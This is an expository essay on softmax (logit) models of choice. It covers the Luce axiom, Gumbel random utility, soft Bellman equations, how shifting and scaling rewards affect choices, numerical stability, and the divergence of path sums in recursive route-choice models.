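# Reward scale and boundedness in softmax models of choice

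## What a softmax model of choice says

A softmax model of choice turns a list of rewards into a list of probabilities. It describes an agent that tends to take the better option but doesn't always take it. The agent might be a shopper, a subject in an experiment, a driver choosing a route or a trained program. Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers use the model to predict choices from rewards and to infer rewards from choices.

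Take three options with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Exponentiating the rewards gives 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each number by that sum gives the probabilities with which the agent picks the options: 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. In general, the agent picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β r_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(β r_j).

Here r_i is the reward of option i. Dividing by the sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. The inverse temperature is β, which was 1 in the example, and the temperature is its reciprocal, τ = 1/β. An exponent must have no units, so β has units of 1/reward. If reward is in dollars, β is in 1/dollars and τ is in dollars.

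Dividing one choice probability by another cancels Z, and taking the natural logarithm leaves the log-odds:

ln[P(i) / P(j)] = β (r_i − r_j).

In the example, the agent is 2.718 times as likely to take the option worth 2 as the option worth 1, and the same ratio holds between the options worth 1 and 0. It holds for any two options whose rewards differ by an amount equal to the temperature, regardless of how large the rewards are or what other options are available.

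| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

As β approaches zero, all options become equally likely regardless of their rewards. As β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one, with any options tied for best sharing it equally.

Economists call the softmax rule the multinomial logit model, and psychologists call it the Luce choice rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that every logistic regression on choice data assumes it. Game theorists use it in quantal response equilibrium, where each player responds noisily to the noisy play of the others, and neuroscientists fit it to behaviour in the laboratory. Two derivations, which assume different sources of randomness, account for much of the rule's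 wide use.

### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, began in 1959 with a constraint on choice probabilities that does not mention reward at all. Write P(a, M) for the probability that the agent picks a from the menu M. Let M′ be a smaller menu, drawn from M, that still contains a, and write P(M′, M) for the total probability that a choice from M lands somewhere in M′. Luce's axiom is

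P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × P(M′, M).

The opening example satisfies this rule. If only the options worth 1 and 2 are on offer, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.731. From the full menu, it chooses one of those two with probability 0.910. The product, 0.665, is the probability that it chooses the option worth 2 from the full menu.

Getting from the axiom to softmax takes one step. Let A be the menu of everything, and define v(a) = P(a, A). Putting A in place of M and rearranging gives

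P(a, M′) = v(a) / Σ_b v(b), with the sum over the options b in M′.

Each option has a positive number v, and its probability on any menu is its v divided by the sum of the v values on that menu. Multiplying every v by the same positive constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and no other change to the v values does. Any positive number is the exponential of some real number, so the modeller can write v(a) = exp(β r(a)), which gives the softmax rule.

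The axiom yields the product βr, up to an added constant, but gives no way to split that product into β and r. It also gives the exponential no psychological content, since taking logarithms of v only changes the notation. The exponential becomes a claim about behaviour only when the modeller has measured reward some other way, such as in money, and asserts that v grows exponentially with it.

The ratio v(a)/v(b) does not depend on what else is on the menu. This property, called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is the weak point of the axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, imagined a person choosing one drink from either a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or a tray with k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same in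 both cases, and under the axiom it is. But if the person values all three drinks equally, adding a second cup of the same coffee to the original menu raises the probability of choosing coffee from one third to one half, although the second cup offers nothing new.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a wider family of models that can account for similarity between options. In these models, the probability of choosing i over j depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the two options, and logit is a special case. A modeller who keeps the plain softmax has to decide what counts as a separate option before fitting the model.

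The axiom has no testable consequences when the data cover only pairs of options. The test is then Luce's product rule, which requires the product of the choice probabilities around any cycle of three options to be the same in both directions. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend this rule to any collection of menus. They show that a dataset fits the Luce rule if and only if the products agree in both directions around every cycle of overlapping menus. They also show that values are comparable only between options connected by a chain of overlapping menus. For example, an experimenter who offers {a, b}, {c, d} and {c, d, e} learns how a compares with b and how c, d and e compare with each other, but not how a compares with c.

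### Reward plus a Gumbel shock

The other derivation gives the agent an inner life. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces a fluctuating internal value, a fixed number plus a random disturbance, and that the subject picks whichever object has the largest value at that moment. Thurstone made the disturbances normal. To get softmax exactly, the modeller gives them a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape that statisticians also call the double exponential or type 1 extreme value distribution:

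P(ε_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

The agent draws an independent shock ε_i for each option and takes the option with the largest r_i + ε_i. Yellott's proof that this gives Luce's rule, a result he credits to Holman and Marley, works by turning the choice into a race:

1. A Gumbel shock of scale τ is the same thing as −τ ln Y_i, where Y_i is an exponential waiting time with mean 1.
2. The sum r_i + ε_i is therefore largest for the option with the smallest Y_i / v_i, where v_i = exp(r_i/τ).
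3. Dividing the waiting time by v_i speeds it up, so that clock i now rings at rate v_i.
4. The probability that clock i rings before all the others is the integral over y from zero to infinity of v_i exp(−y Σ_j v_j), which equals v_i / Σ_j v_j.

That is the softmax rule with β = 1/τ. In the opening example the three clocks ring at rates 1, 2.718 and 7.389.

The temperature sets the size of the shocks. A Gumbel shock of scale τ has a standard deviation of about 1.28τ. With τ = 1, this is larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring options, which is why the agent misses the best option a third of the time. The shock has a mean of about 0.58τ, but adding the same constant to every shock doesn't change any choice, so modellers usually shift the mean to zero.

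Choices between pairs of options give little reason to believe that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Luce noted that normal shocks give almost the same predictions for pairs, and Yellott found other distributions, none of them appealing, that give exactly the same ones. Yellott proved that once the data also include choices from triples, only Gumbel shocks reproduce Luce's rule. He also proved that among models with independent, identically distributed shocks, only the Gumbel model keeps the probability of choosing coffee fixed when the host multiplies the number of each drink by k. These results depend on independence. A common shock that raises or lowers all options by the same amount doesn't change any choice, so without independence an observer cannot recover the distribution of the shocks from choices.

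In econometrics, the model dates to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). John Rust extended it in 1987 to decisions made over time.

### Whose randomness

In Luce's account the behaviour itself is random, and the choice probabilities are not derived from anything else. In the random utility account the agent sees all the shocks and takes the best option with certainty, so only the observer, who does not see them, needs probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why econometricians want these hidden shocks. Without them, an optimal agent would almost always have a single best action, and the model could not explain why two people in the same observed situation act differently.

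The hidden part may be one person's changing mood or a lasting difference between people. According to He and Natenzon, the probability in psychology and experimental economics describes variability in one individual's choices. A modeller who pools one choice from each of a thousand people is measuring variability across people, even if the formula is identical.

Machine learning researchers often give another account, in which the agent randomises on purpose. It maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its choice probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out they are. The probabilities that maximise this sum are again softmax. Rawat and Rust find this odd as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choice probabilities. One reply treats the entropy term as a penalty for acquiring information.

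Choice data will not distinguish the shock model from the entropy model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same distribution of observable behaviour when their scales match and the shocks have mean zero. They differ in how well the agent is doing under each model.

In the opening example, the average reward of the option taken, excluding shocks, is 1.575. With mean-zero shocks, the average of the largest r_i + ε_i is τ ln Z, here 2.408. The difference of 0.832 is the average shock on the option the agent takes, and it equals the entropy of the three probabilities. Compared with an agent that always takes the third option and averages 2, this agent does better if the shocks are real tastes, but worse by 0.425 if they are mistakes. An economist who wants to measure welfare has to decide whether the shocks are tastes or mistakes, and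 can't tell which from the choice frequencies.

### Sequences of decisions

Many choices affect later ones, and the standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which contains everything about the situation that affects what follows. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with reward one step later multiplied by the discount factor γ, reward two steps later by γ², and so on. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a terminal state leads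 only back to itself and always gives zero reward.

For an agent that acts optimally from the next step onward, the Q-values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max_b Q*(s′, b)],

where E averages over the next state s′. Rust's extension adds a fresh set of Gumbel shocks at every step. Given the state, the new shocks must not depend on earlier shocks or actions. An agent that looks ahead to s′ knows that it will see new shocks there and pick the best sum, and the average of that best sum is the log-sum from the single choice. Replacing the maximum by the log-sum gives the soft Bellman equation:

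Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = τ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

The solution Q is the soft Q-value, and the agent takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

With n actions, V(s) lies between the largest Q-value in the state and that value plus τ ln n. As τ goes to zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. Kang assumes a bounded reward and a discount factor γ below one, and shows that applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two candidate Q functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. An agent that receives τ times the entropy of its policy as a bonus at every step has the same equation and the same policy. If the shocks have a nonzero mean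 m, every Q-value shifts by γm/(1−γ) and the policy does not change.

Notation differs between papers, so it helps to check the symbols before copying a formula from one to another. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the temperature. Kang also uses β for the discount factor and fixes the temperature at 1 for most of his note. Skalse and colleagues use β for the inverse temperature and τ for the transition probabilities.

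### Three rules under one name

"Softmax", "Boltzmann" and "maximum entropy" are loose labels in work on sequential choice, and at least three different rules travel under them.

Boltzmann rationality applies softmax to the optimal Q-values, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). Skalse and colleagues use the advantage instead, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. This gives the same policy because it subtracts the same number from the Q-value of every action in that state. The agent is a little inconsistent, because it values each action as if it would behave perfectly from the next step onward, but it continues to behave noisily.

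The maximum causal entropy rule applies softmax to the soft Q-values, which account for the agent's own later shocks or randomising. Econometricians who fit Rust's model use this rule, whatever they call it.

The trajectory rule assigns probabilities to complete sequences of states and actions rather than to individual actions. Each sequence's probability is proportional to exp(β × return) multiplied by the probability of the chance events in it. The same weights result from treating exponentiated reward as the probability of an artificial "optimality" variable.

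The rules give different results on two small problems. Both problems have β = 1, no discounting and a value of zero after the end. In the menu problem, the agent can stop immediately for a reward of 2, or continue with no immediate reward to the three-way choice with rewards 0, 1 and 2. In the gamble problem, it can take a certain reward of 2, or toss a fair coin for a reward of 4 or 0.

| Rule | Probability of continuing to the menu | Probability of taking the gamble |
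|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Trajectory rule | 0.600 | 0.790 |

In the menu problem, the optimal Q-value is 2 for both actions, so the Boltzmann-rational agent is indifferent. The soft Q-value of continuing is 2.408, because the menu offers three chances of a good shock or, on the entropy interpretation, an opportunity to randomise. The trajectory rule gives the same answer as the soft Q-values, because three of the four histories run through the menu and their combined weight is 11.107 out of a total of 18.496.

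The rules no longer agree when one of the actions is the coin flip. Both actions have an expected reward of 2, so the two rules built on Q-values leave the agent indifferent. The trajectory rule exponentiates the return before averaging, so the history that ends in 4 gets most of the probability. Although the coin is fair, the rule gives the winning histories a probability of 0.98 among those in which the agent gambles, so it describes an agent that expects to be lucky.

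With discounting, the trajectory rule in effect raises the temperature at every step, so the rules give different choice probabilities even in a world without chance. With γ = 0.5, the trajectory rule halves the second-stage rewards inside the exponent, and an agent that has reached the menu takes the best option with probability 0.506. Under the other two rules, that probability is still 0.665.

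These differences also affect inference. Suppose an observer sees agents continue to the menu 60% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 fully explain this. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has to infer an extra reward of about 0.41 for continuing, which does not exist.

Whichever rule the modeller adopts, they must still choose a zero point and a unit for the reward. In a single choice only differences in reward matter, so zero can go anywhere, but its position matters in a sequence that may end early in a terminal state with zero reward. The unit is tied to β, because only the product of β and reward enters the formula. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* describes the usual practice of setting the scale parameter to 1 and estimating the other coefficients. It warns that a scale the data cannot identify still exists and matters when someone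 applies the model in a specific context.

Finally, the modeler decides whether to bound reward. An option with any finite reward has some probability of being chosen. If rewards run from 0 to 2 and β is 1, the best option can be at most 7.4 times as likely as the worst.

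## What shifting, scaling and exponentiating do to a single choice

The table shows what happens to the choice probabilities in the opening example when a modeller adds 10 to every reward, doubles it, or replaces it with its exponential. The last column uses a different rule, in which each option's probability is its share of the total reward.

| Change | Rewards | Softmax, β = 1 | In proportion to reward |
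|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |
| Add 10 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.303, 0.333, 0.364 |
| Double | 0, 2, 4 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |
| Exponentiate | 1, 2.718, 7.389 | 0.002, 0.009, 0.989 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |

### Adding a constant

Add c to every reward. The numerator of the softmax formula becomes exp(β(r_i + c)), which equals exp(βc) exp(β r_i). Every term of the partition function gains the same factor, so Z becomes exp(βc) Z, and the factor cancels:

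P′(i) = exp(βc) exp(β r_i) / [exp(βc) Z] = P(i).

No other change to the rewards leaves every probability the same at a fixed β. Skalse and colleagues prove this in a short lemma. Any change to a list of rewards amounts to adding some number g_i to each r_i, where g_i may differ from one option to the next. Suppose the new rewards give the same probabilities as the old ones, and write Z′ for the new partition function. Then

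exp(β(r_i + g_i)) / Z′ = exp(β r_i) / Z, and so exp(β g_i) = Z′/Z.

The right-hand side is the same for every option. Each g_i therefore equals τ ln(Z′/Z), which means that the change was a shift.

The lemma applies to the specific rewards in a list, so an operation that isn't a shift in general can still act as one on that list. Doubling rewards of 5, 5 and 5 adds 5 to each, and the agent remains indifferent. Squaring rewards of 0 and 1 leaves both unchanged, which is a shift of zero.

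The cancellation limits which terms are useful in the reward. A commuter's income may make her happier however she travels, but if it adds the same amount to the rewards for the bus and the car, it has no effect on the predicted choice. Income matters only if it changes the difference between the two rewards, for example by making the time she saves by driving worth more to her.

A shift does change other quantities. Adding 10 to every reward raises the average reward of the chosen option from 1.575 to 11.575 and τ ln Z from 2.408 to 12.408. The proof also assumes that every option receives the constant exactly once, which may not hold when a constant is added at every step of a longer problem.

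### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number k changes each exponent in the formula from β r_i to β(k r_i), which equals (βk) r_i. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would with the original rewards and an inverse temperature of βk. For example, doubling the rewards at β = 1 gives the same probabilities as the original rewards at β = 2.

Doubling the log-odds squares the odds. The agent was 2.718 times as likely to take the best option as the middle one, and is now 7.389 times as likely. A modeller can therefore change the temperature without knowing the rewards, by raising each probability to the power k and dividing by the new total. The squares of the original probabilities are 0.0081, 0.0599 and 0.4425, which add to 0.5105. Dividing by that sum gives 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867.

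Scaling the rewards changes behaviour only when the shocks stay the same size. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, states that multiplying utility by a positive number does not change the probability of choosing an option, but there the multiplication covers the random shock as well as the reward. If r_i + ε_i is the largest sum on the menu, then k(r_i + ε_i) is still the largest, and the agent takes the same option. The shocks are now k times as large, so the temperature changes from τ to kτ and the inverse temperature from β to β/k. The exponent is therefore (β/k)(k r_i) = β r_i, the same as before.

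### Exponentiating before applying softmax

Softmax already exponentiates once. The results are Luce's values, v_i = exp(β r_i), and the agent chooses in proportion to them. They make it easy to see why a shift and a scaling behave so differently:

- Adding c to every reward multiplies every v by exp(βc).
- Multiplying every reward by k raises every v to the power k.

In the example, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Adding 10 to each reward multiplies each of these values by about 22,026 and doesn't change its share of the total. Doubling the rewards squares the values, to 1, 7.389 and 54.598, which gives the largest value a bigger share.

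A modeller who feeds the values themselves to softmax exponentiates a second time. At β = 1 the rule becomes

P(i) = exp(exp(r_i)) / Σ_j exp(exp(r_j)).

Exponentiating the rewards 0, 1 and 2 gives 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Softmax exponentiates these again, giving 2.718, 15.15 and 1,618, so the best option is chosen with probability 0.989. Exponentiating the rewards keeps the options in the same order but changes the gaps between them from 1 and 1 to 1.718 and 4.671. No value of β applied to 0, 1 and 2 can reproduce the new probabilities, because multiplying evenly spaced rewards by a constant keeps them evenly spaced.

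The second exponential also removes shift invariance. Since exp(r_i + c) = exp(c) exp(r_i), adding a constant c to every reward has the same effect as multiplying β by exp(c). The next table shows the result of adding a constant to rewards of 0, 1 and 2 before exponentiating them and applying softmax at β = 1.

| Constant added first | Inverse temperature it acts as | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
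| −2 | 0.135 | 0.216, 0.272, 0.512 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.075, 0.141, 0.784 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.002, 0.009, 0.989 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.00000003, 0.000003, 0.999997 |

Suppose one analyst measures reward from the worst option and writes 0, 1, 2, while a second measures it from the best and writes −2, −1, 0. Under plain softmax, their models make the same predictions. If both exponentiate the rewards before applying softmax, the first predicts that the agent takes the best option 99% of the time, and the second predicts 51%.

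Units are also a problem, because the exponential of a reward in dollars has no meaning until the modeller divides the reward by some reference amount. Changing that amount changes the relative sizes of the gaps between the exponentiated rewards, and adjusting the outer β cannot undo this.

### Choosing in proportion to reward

The rule in the last column of the first table is

P(i) = r_i / Σ_j r_j.

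Proportional choice is Luce's rule with the reward itself in place of v. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it gives the best option a probability of 0.667, which is close to the 0.665 under softmax only by coincidence. Under proportional choice, adding 10 to every reward makes the three options nearly equally likely, while doubling the rewards has no effect.

Choosing in proportion to a positive reward r is the same as applying softmax at β = 1 to ln r, because r equals exp(ln r). Multiplying every r by k adds ln k to every logarithm, and that shift cancels. Adding a constant to every r changes the gaps between the logarithms, and so the choice probabilities. For example, adding 10 to rewards of 1 and 2 shrinks the gap between their logarithms from 0.693 to 0.087.

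Proportional choice therefore needs a reward scale with a true zero point. An agent that follows it never chooses an option with zero reward when a better one is available, and a negative reward would give a negative probability or a meaningless total. Softmax allows negative rewards because their exponentials are positive.

An experimenter could tell the rules apart by offering choices between two money prizes. The table gives the probability of choosing the larger prize, with reward in dollars and β equal to 1 per dollar.

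| Prizes | Softmax | In proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or $2 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| $11 or $12 | 0.731 | 0.522 |
| $100 or $200 | more than 0.999 | 0.667 |

Choice probabilities under softmax depend only on the difference between the prizes, while under proportional choice they depend only on the ratio. Which rule describes people better depends on the case, and we can't determine it from the algebra.

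A modeller can also raise each reward r to a power k and let the agent choose in proportion to r^k, which is softmax over ln r with β = k. Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues characterise a version of Luce's model with fixed scales and exponents in *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, as part of a study of models that attach two or more ratio scales to each option. A practical advantage of the exponent is that it has no units. Changing money from dollars to cents multiplies every r^k by 100^k, which cancels, so k keeps its value. In a softmax over money itself, β has to change with the unit to keep the same choice probabilities.

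### The kind of measurement that results

Measurement theorists classify scales by how much freedom remains in assigning the numbers. Narens and Luce (1986) describe a ratio scale as unique up to the choice of unit. Length is an example, since choosing the metre fixes the number for a table's length. Luce's values v are also on a ratio scale, because choices determine them up to a common multiplier.

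Taking logarithms turns the free multiplier into a free added constant. Yellott finds the same freedom in all the random utility models he studies. Once the modeller specifies the distribution of the shocks, the scale values in these models are unique up to an added constant. Softmax choices therefore measure reward in units of the temperature, with no natural zero.

An analyst who knows β can find the difference between two options' rewards by multiplying their log-odds by τ = 1/β. The logarithms of the probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 are −2.408, −1.408 and −0.408. These are the original rewards minus 2.408, so using them as rewards at β = 1 would give the same probabilities. If the analyst knows from elsewhere that the temperature is $5, neighbouring options differ by $5 and the best is worth $10 more than the worst.

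Calendar years behave similarly. A thousand years passed between the years 1000 and 2000, but it makes no sense to call the year 2000 twice the year 1000. Likewise, an option worth 2 seems twice as good as an option worth 1, but adding 10 to both rewards makes them 12 and 11, which changes the ratio. If the best option beats the worst by twice as much as the middle one does, shifting or scaling the rewards doesn't change this, so the comparison makes sense even when β is unknown.

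An agent that always took the best option would reveal only the order of its rewards, because exponentiating them, or changing them in any other way that kept their order, would not change any of its choices. Skalse and colleagues make this point about comparisons between sequences of actions, where a softmax agent's errors also carry information about the size of reward differences. They add that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

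Even the ratio of two gaps depends on the form of the noise. Suppose an agent picks the better option 73.1% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another. Under softmax, the second gap is 4.6 times the first. If the shocks are normal instead, with the same spread in both pairs, it is 3.8 times the first.

### Errors in code and data

Programs often expect log scores where users supply probabilities. Machine learning engineers train classifiers with a function that converts one score per category into probabilities and compares them with the correct labels. TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has one such function called *softmax cross entropy with logits*. TensorFlow's developers describe the scores in its documentation as "unnormalized log probabilities" and warn users not to pass it the output of a softmax, because the function applies softmax itself.

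Applying softmax a second time at β = 1 turns probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 into 0.253, 0.296 and 0.451. The second pass makes the probabilities more equal because its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no option can come out more than 2.718 times as likely as another. If a classifier assigns a probability of 1 to one of ten categories, a second softmax reduces it to 0.232. Applying softmax at β = 1 to the logarithms of the probabilities returns the probabilities unchanged.

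Passing already exponentiated scores to the softmax produces the opposite error and usually makes the choice look far too certain. This can happen when an analyst copies odds ratios, which are exponentiated coefficients, from a regression table. Adding a constant to the original rewards quickly reveals the mistake, because the probabilities will change if there is an extra exponential. It will not reveal a double softmax, because the first softmax removes the constant. A better test is to check that the log-odds between two options equal β times the difference between their original rewards.

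Changing the unit of reward multiplies every reward by a constant, so β must be divided by that constant to keep the choice probabilities the same. If β is 1 when rewards are in dollars, it is 0.01 when they are in cents. An analyst who converts rewards of 0, 1 and 2 dollars to 0, 100 and 200 cents but leaves β at 1 predicts that the agent will almost always choose the best option. If the analyst instead records the rewards in thousands of dollars, again with β = 1, the predicted choice probabilities are 0.333, 0.333 and 0.334. A reported β therefore means little without the unit of reward, and two studies that report the same value may describe very different behaviour.

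Standardising rewards separately in each choice set also rescales them, but this is harder to spot. Subtracting the set's mean is a shift, so it does not change the choice probabilities. Dividing by the set's standard deviation s gives each set its own inverse temperature, β/s. For example, rewards of (0, 1, 2), (0, 0.1, 0.2) and (0, 10, 20) all become (−1, 0, 1), so with β = 1 the model predicts choice probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 for all three sets. Without standardisation, the same β would give the best option a probability of 0.37 in the second set and more than 0.9999 in the third.

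With two options, standardising the rewards removes all information about the size of the difference between them. The standardised rewards are always −0.707 and 0.707, so at β = 1 the predicted probability of choosing the better option is always 0.804.

Standardising by menu also makes the odds between two options depend on what else is available. When only options worth 1 and 2 are on offer, the agent is 4.1 times as likely to take the better one. Adding an option worth −10 increases the standard deviation and cuts that ratio to 1.16. An analyst who believes that people rescale rewards this way can include the rescaling in the model as a hypothesis about behaviour. One who just wants convenient numbers should divide the rewards in every menu by the same standard deviation and multiply β by it.

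One adjustment that differs from menu to menu is harmless and useful. Computers can't store the exponentials of large numbers. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the largest exponents common number formats can handle: about 11 in half precision, 88.7 in single precision and 710 in double precision. With rewards of 1000, 1001 and 1002 and β = 1, the plain formula fails in all three formats.

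The standard remedy is to subtract the largest reward first. This gives −2, −1 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and the probabilities are the same as before, 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. After the subtraction, no exponential can exceed 1, and the sum is at least 1. If an option is so poor that its exponential rounds to zero, the error in the sum is negligible. Subtracting also helps when all the rewards are very negative. In double precision, the exponential of anything much below −744 becomes zero, so without the subtraction a program would divide zero by zero.

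Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found the shifted formula about as accurate as the plain one. They recommend the shifted formula over a popular variant that avoids division by computing exp(x_i − ln Σ_j exp(x_j)), where x_i stands for β r_i. Their error bound for the variant gets worse as the rewards spread out, and the variant tended to produce larger errors in their experiments. A program that also computes ln Z has to add the subtracted maximum back at the end, because the shift changes Z.

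Once rounding has erased the differences between rewards, subtracting the maximum cannot recover them. Half precision stores numbers near 10,000 only in steps of 8, so adding 10,000 to rewards of 0, 1 and 2 makes all three round to 10,000, and the agent appears indifferent.

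## Adding a constant to the reward over many steps

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step increases a path's total reward by c times the number of steps in the path. This leaves the choice probabilities unchanged if all paths have the same number of steps, but changes them if some paths are longer than others.

### When every path has the same length

If every path lasts T steps and there is no discounting, adding c to each step's reward adds cT to every return. Under the trajectory rule, every weight exp(β × return) is multiplied by exp(βcT), which cancels in normalization. Under the two rules built on Q-values, every Q-value rises by ck when k steps remain. The rise is the same for every action, so the agent behaves as before. With discounting, the rise is c(1−γ^k)/(1−γ), which is still the same for every action.

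In a discounted problem that never ends, the constant adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1−γ), to every Q-value. The soft Bellman equation confirms this. Let Q be the solution for the reward r, add c to r, and try Q + c/(1−γ) as the new solution. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to the log-sum V, so the right-hand side becomes

r + c + γ E[V(s′)] + γc/(1−γ) = Q + c/(1−γ).

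The guess therefore solves the new equation, and it is the only bounded solution because the problem is discounted and the reward is bounded. The same argument works for the ordinary Bellman equation, with the maximum in place of the log-sum.

With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every Q-value by 100. A numerical method may also make a large error in this common level that is hard to detect. Rawat and Rust point out that if every value is too high by C, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only (1−γ)C. With the same γ, an error of 100 in every value produces a mismatch of only 1. This error doesn't affect the agent's choices, so some methods subtract the mismatch at one reference state from the mismatch at every other state and fit only the differences in value between states.

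### When some paths are longer

A traveller chooses between a route of two steps and a route of four. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 1 and there is no discounting. The traveller decides only at the start and the outcomes are deterministic, so the three softmax rules give the same choice probabilities.

| Added to each step | Return, short route | Return, long route | Probability of the short route |
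|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

Adding c to the reward for each step changes the log-odds between a path of m steps and a path of n steps by βc(m − n). Here the traveller goes from strongly preferring the short route to strongly preferring the long one, although each shift changes the reward for every step by the same amount.

A negative reward makes another step worse than being finished, and a positive one makes it better, so choices can reveal the level of the reward. Suppose an observer knows that β is 1 and sees the traveller take the short route 88% of the time. If the observer assumes that all steps are alike, they can infer that each step has a reward of −1. The inference depends on that assumption, because steps with zero reward and a single penalty of 2 on the long route would also produce 88%.

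In the formal model, the traveller stays in a terminal state with zero reward after arriving. Simulations usually stop at arrival, so a program that adds c to every simulated step leaves the terminal reward at zero. If the modeller also adds c in the terminal state and γ is below 1, a path that arrives after T steps gains c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) on the way and γ^T c/(1−γ) afterwards. The total is c/(1−γ) for every T, so the shift again doesn't affect the choice probabilities.

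The usual labels, episodic and non-episodic, are not enough to determine whether a shift is safe. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a problem episodic if every policy is certain to reach the terminal state within some fixed number of steps, and non-episodic if no policy can ever reach it. The two-route problem is episodic, since every policy ends within four steps, but a per-step shift still reverses the traveller's preference. In a non-episodic problem with discounting, the shift is always harmless. Many problems are neither, because the agent can reach the end but can also put it off indefinitely.

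A modeller who wants to raise all returns by the same amount can add the constant once, to the reward for the first step. Adding it to the reward on arrival works only without discounting. With discounting, a positive constant added on arrival raises the return of a shorter route more, because the traveller receives it sooner.

### Loops and infinite sums

Route choice researchers often use a model called recursive logit, in which a traveller applies the softmax rule at each junction to choose the next link. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes the task as an inverse shortest path problem with noisy data. According to the tutorial, recursive models let researchers predict routes without first listing candidates. However, a network with loops has infinitely many routes, and without discounting the sum Z over them may be infinite.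 This difficulty is well known in the field. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) cites both Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström and a paper by Mai and Frejinger on the convergence of undiscounted models.

The simplest case is a junction with an exit of reward 0 and one loop of reward r that leads back to the junction. The traveller may go round any number of times before leaving. At β = 1, a path with k turns has weight exp(kr), so

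Z = 1 + exp(r) + exp(2r) + … = 1/(1 − exp(r)).

The sum is finite only if r is negative. With r = −1, it is 1.58.

If the junction has n loops, each with reward r, there are n^k different paths with k turns, so Z becomes 1/(1 − n exp(r)), which is finite only if n exp(r) is below 1. With two loops at r = −1, n exp(r) is 0.736 and Z is finite. With three, it is 1.104, and the sum diverges even though every loop has a negative reward, because the number of paths grows faster with k than the weight of each path shrinks.

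In the random utility account, with mean-zero Gumbel shocks and a temperature of 1, the best of three equal loops comes with an average shock of ln 3, about 1.10. Each loop costs 1, so the traveller gains about 0.1 on average by going round and never has a reason to stop. For the model to work, each of n equal loops must cost more than τ ln n, where τ is the temperature. The next table shows how three loops behave as their cost approaches this limit.

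| Cost of each loop | Z | Average number of turns before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 3.02 | 2.02 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| 1.1 | 721 | 720 |
| 1 | infinite | none defined |

A model can therefore have a finite Z and still make absurd predictions.

A matrix M can represent a whole network, with one row and one column for each junction except the destination. The entry in row i and column j is the sum of exp(βr) over all links from junction i to junction j. The same entry in the k-th power of M is the total weight of all k-link paths from i to j. If every junction lies on some route to the destination, Z is finite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1. For a single junction with n loops, that eigenvalue is n exp(βr).

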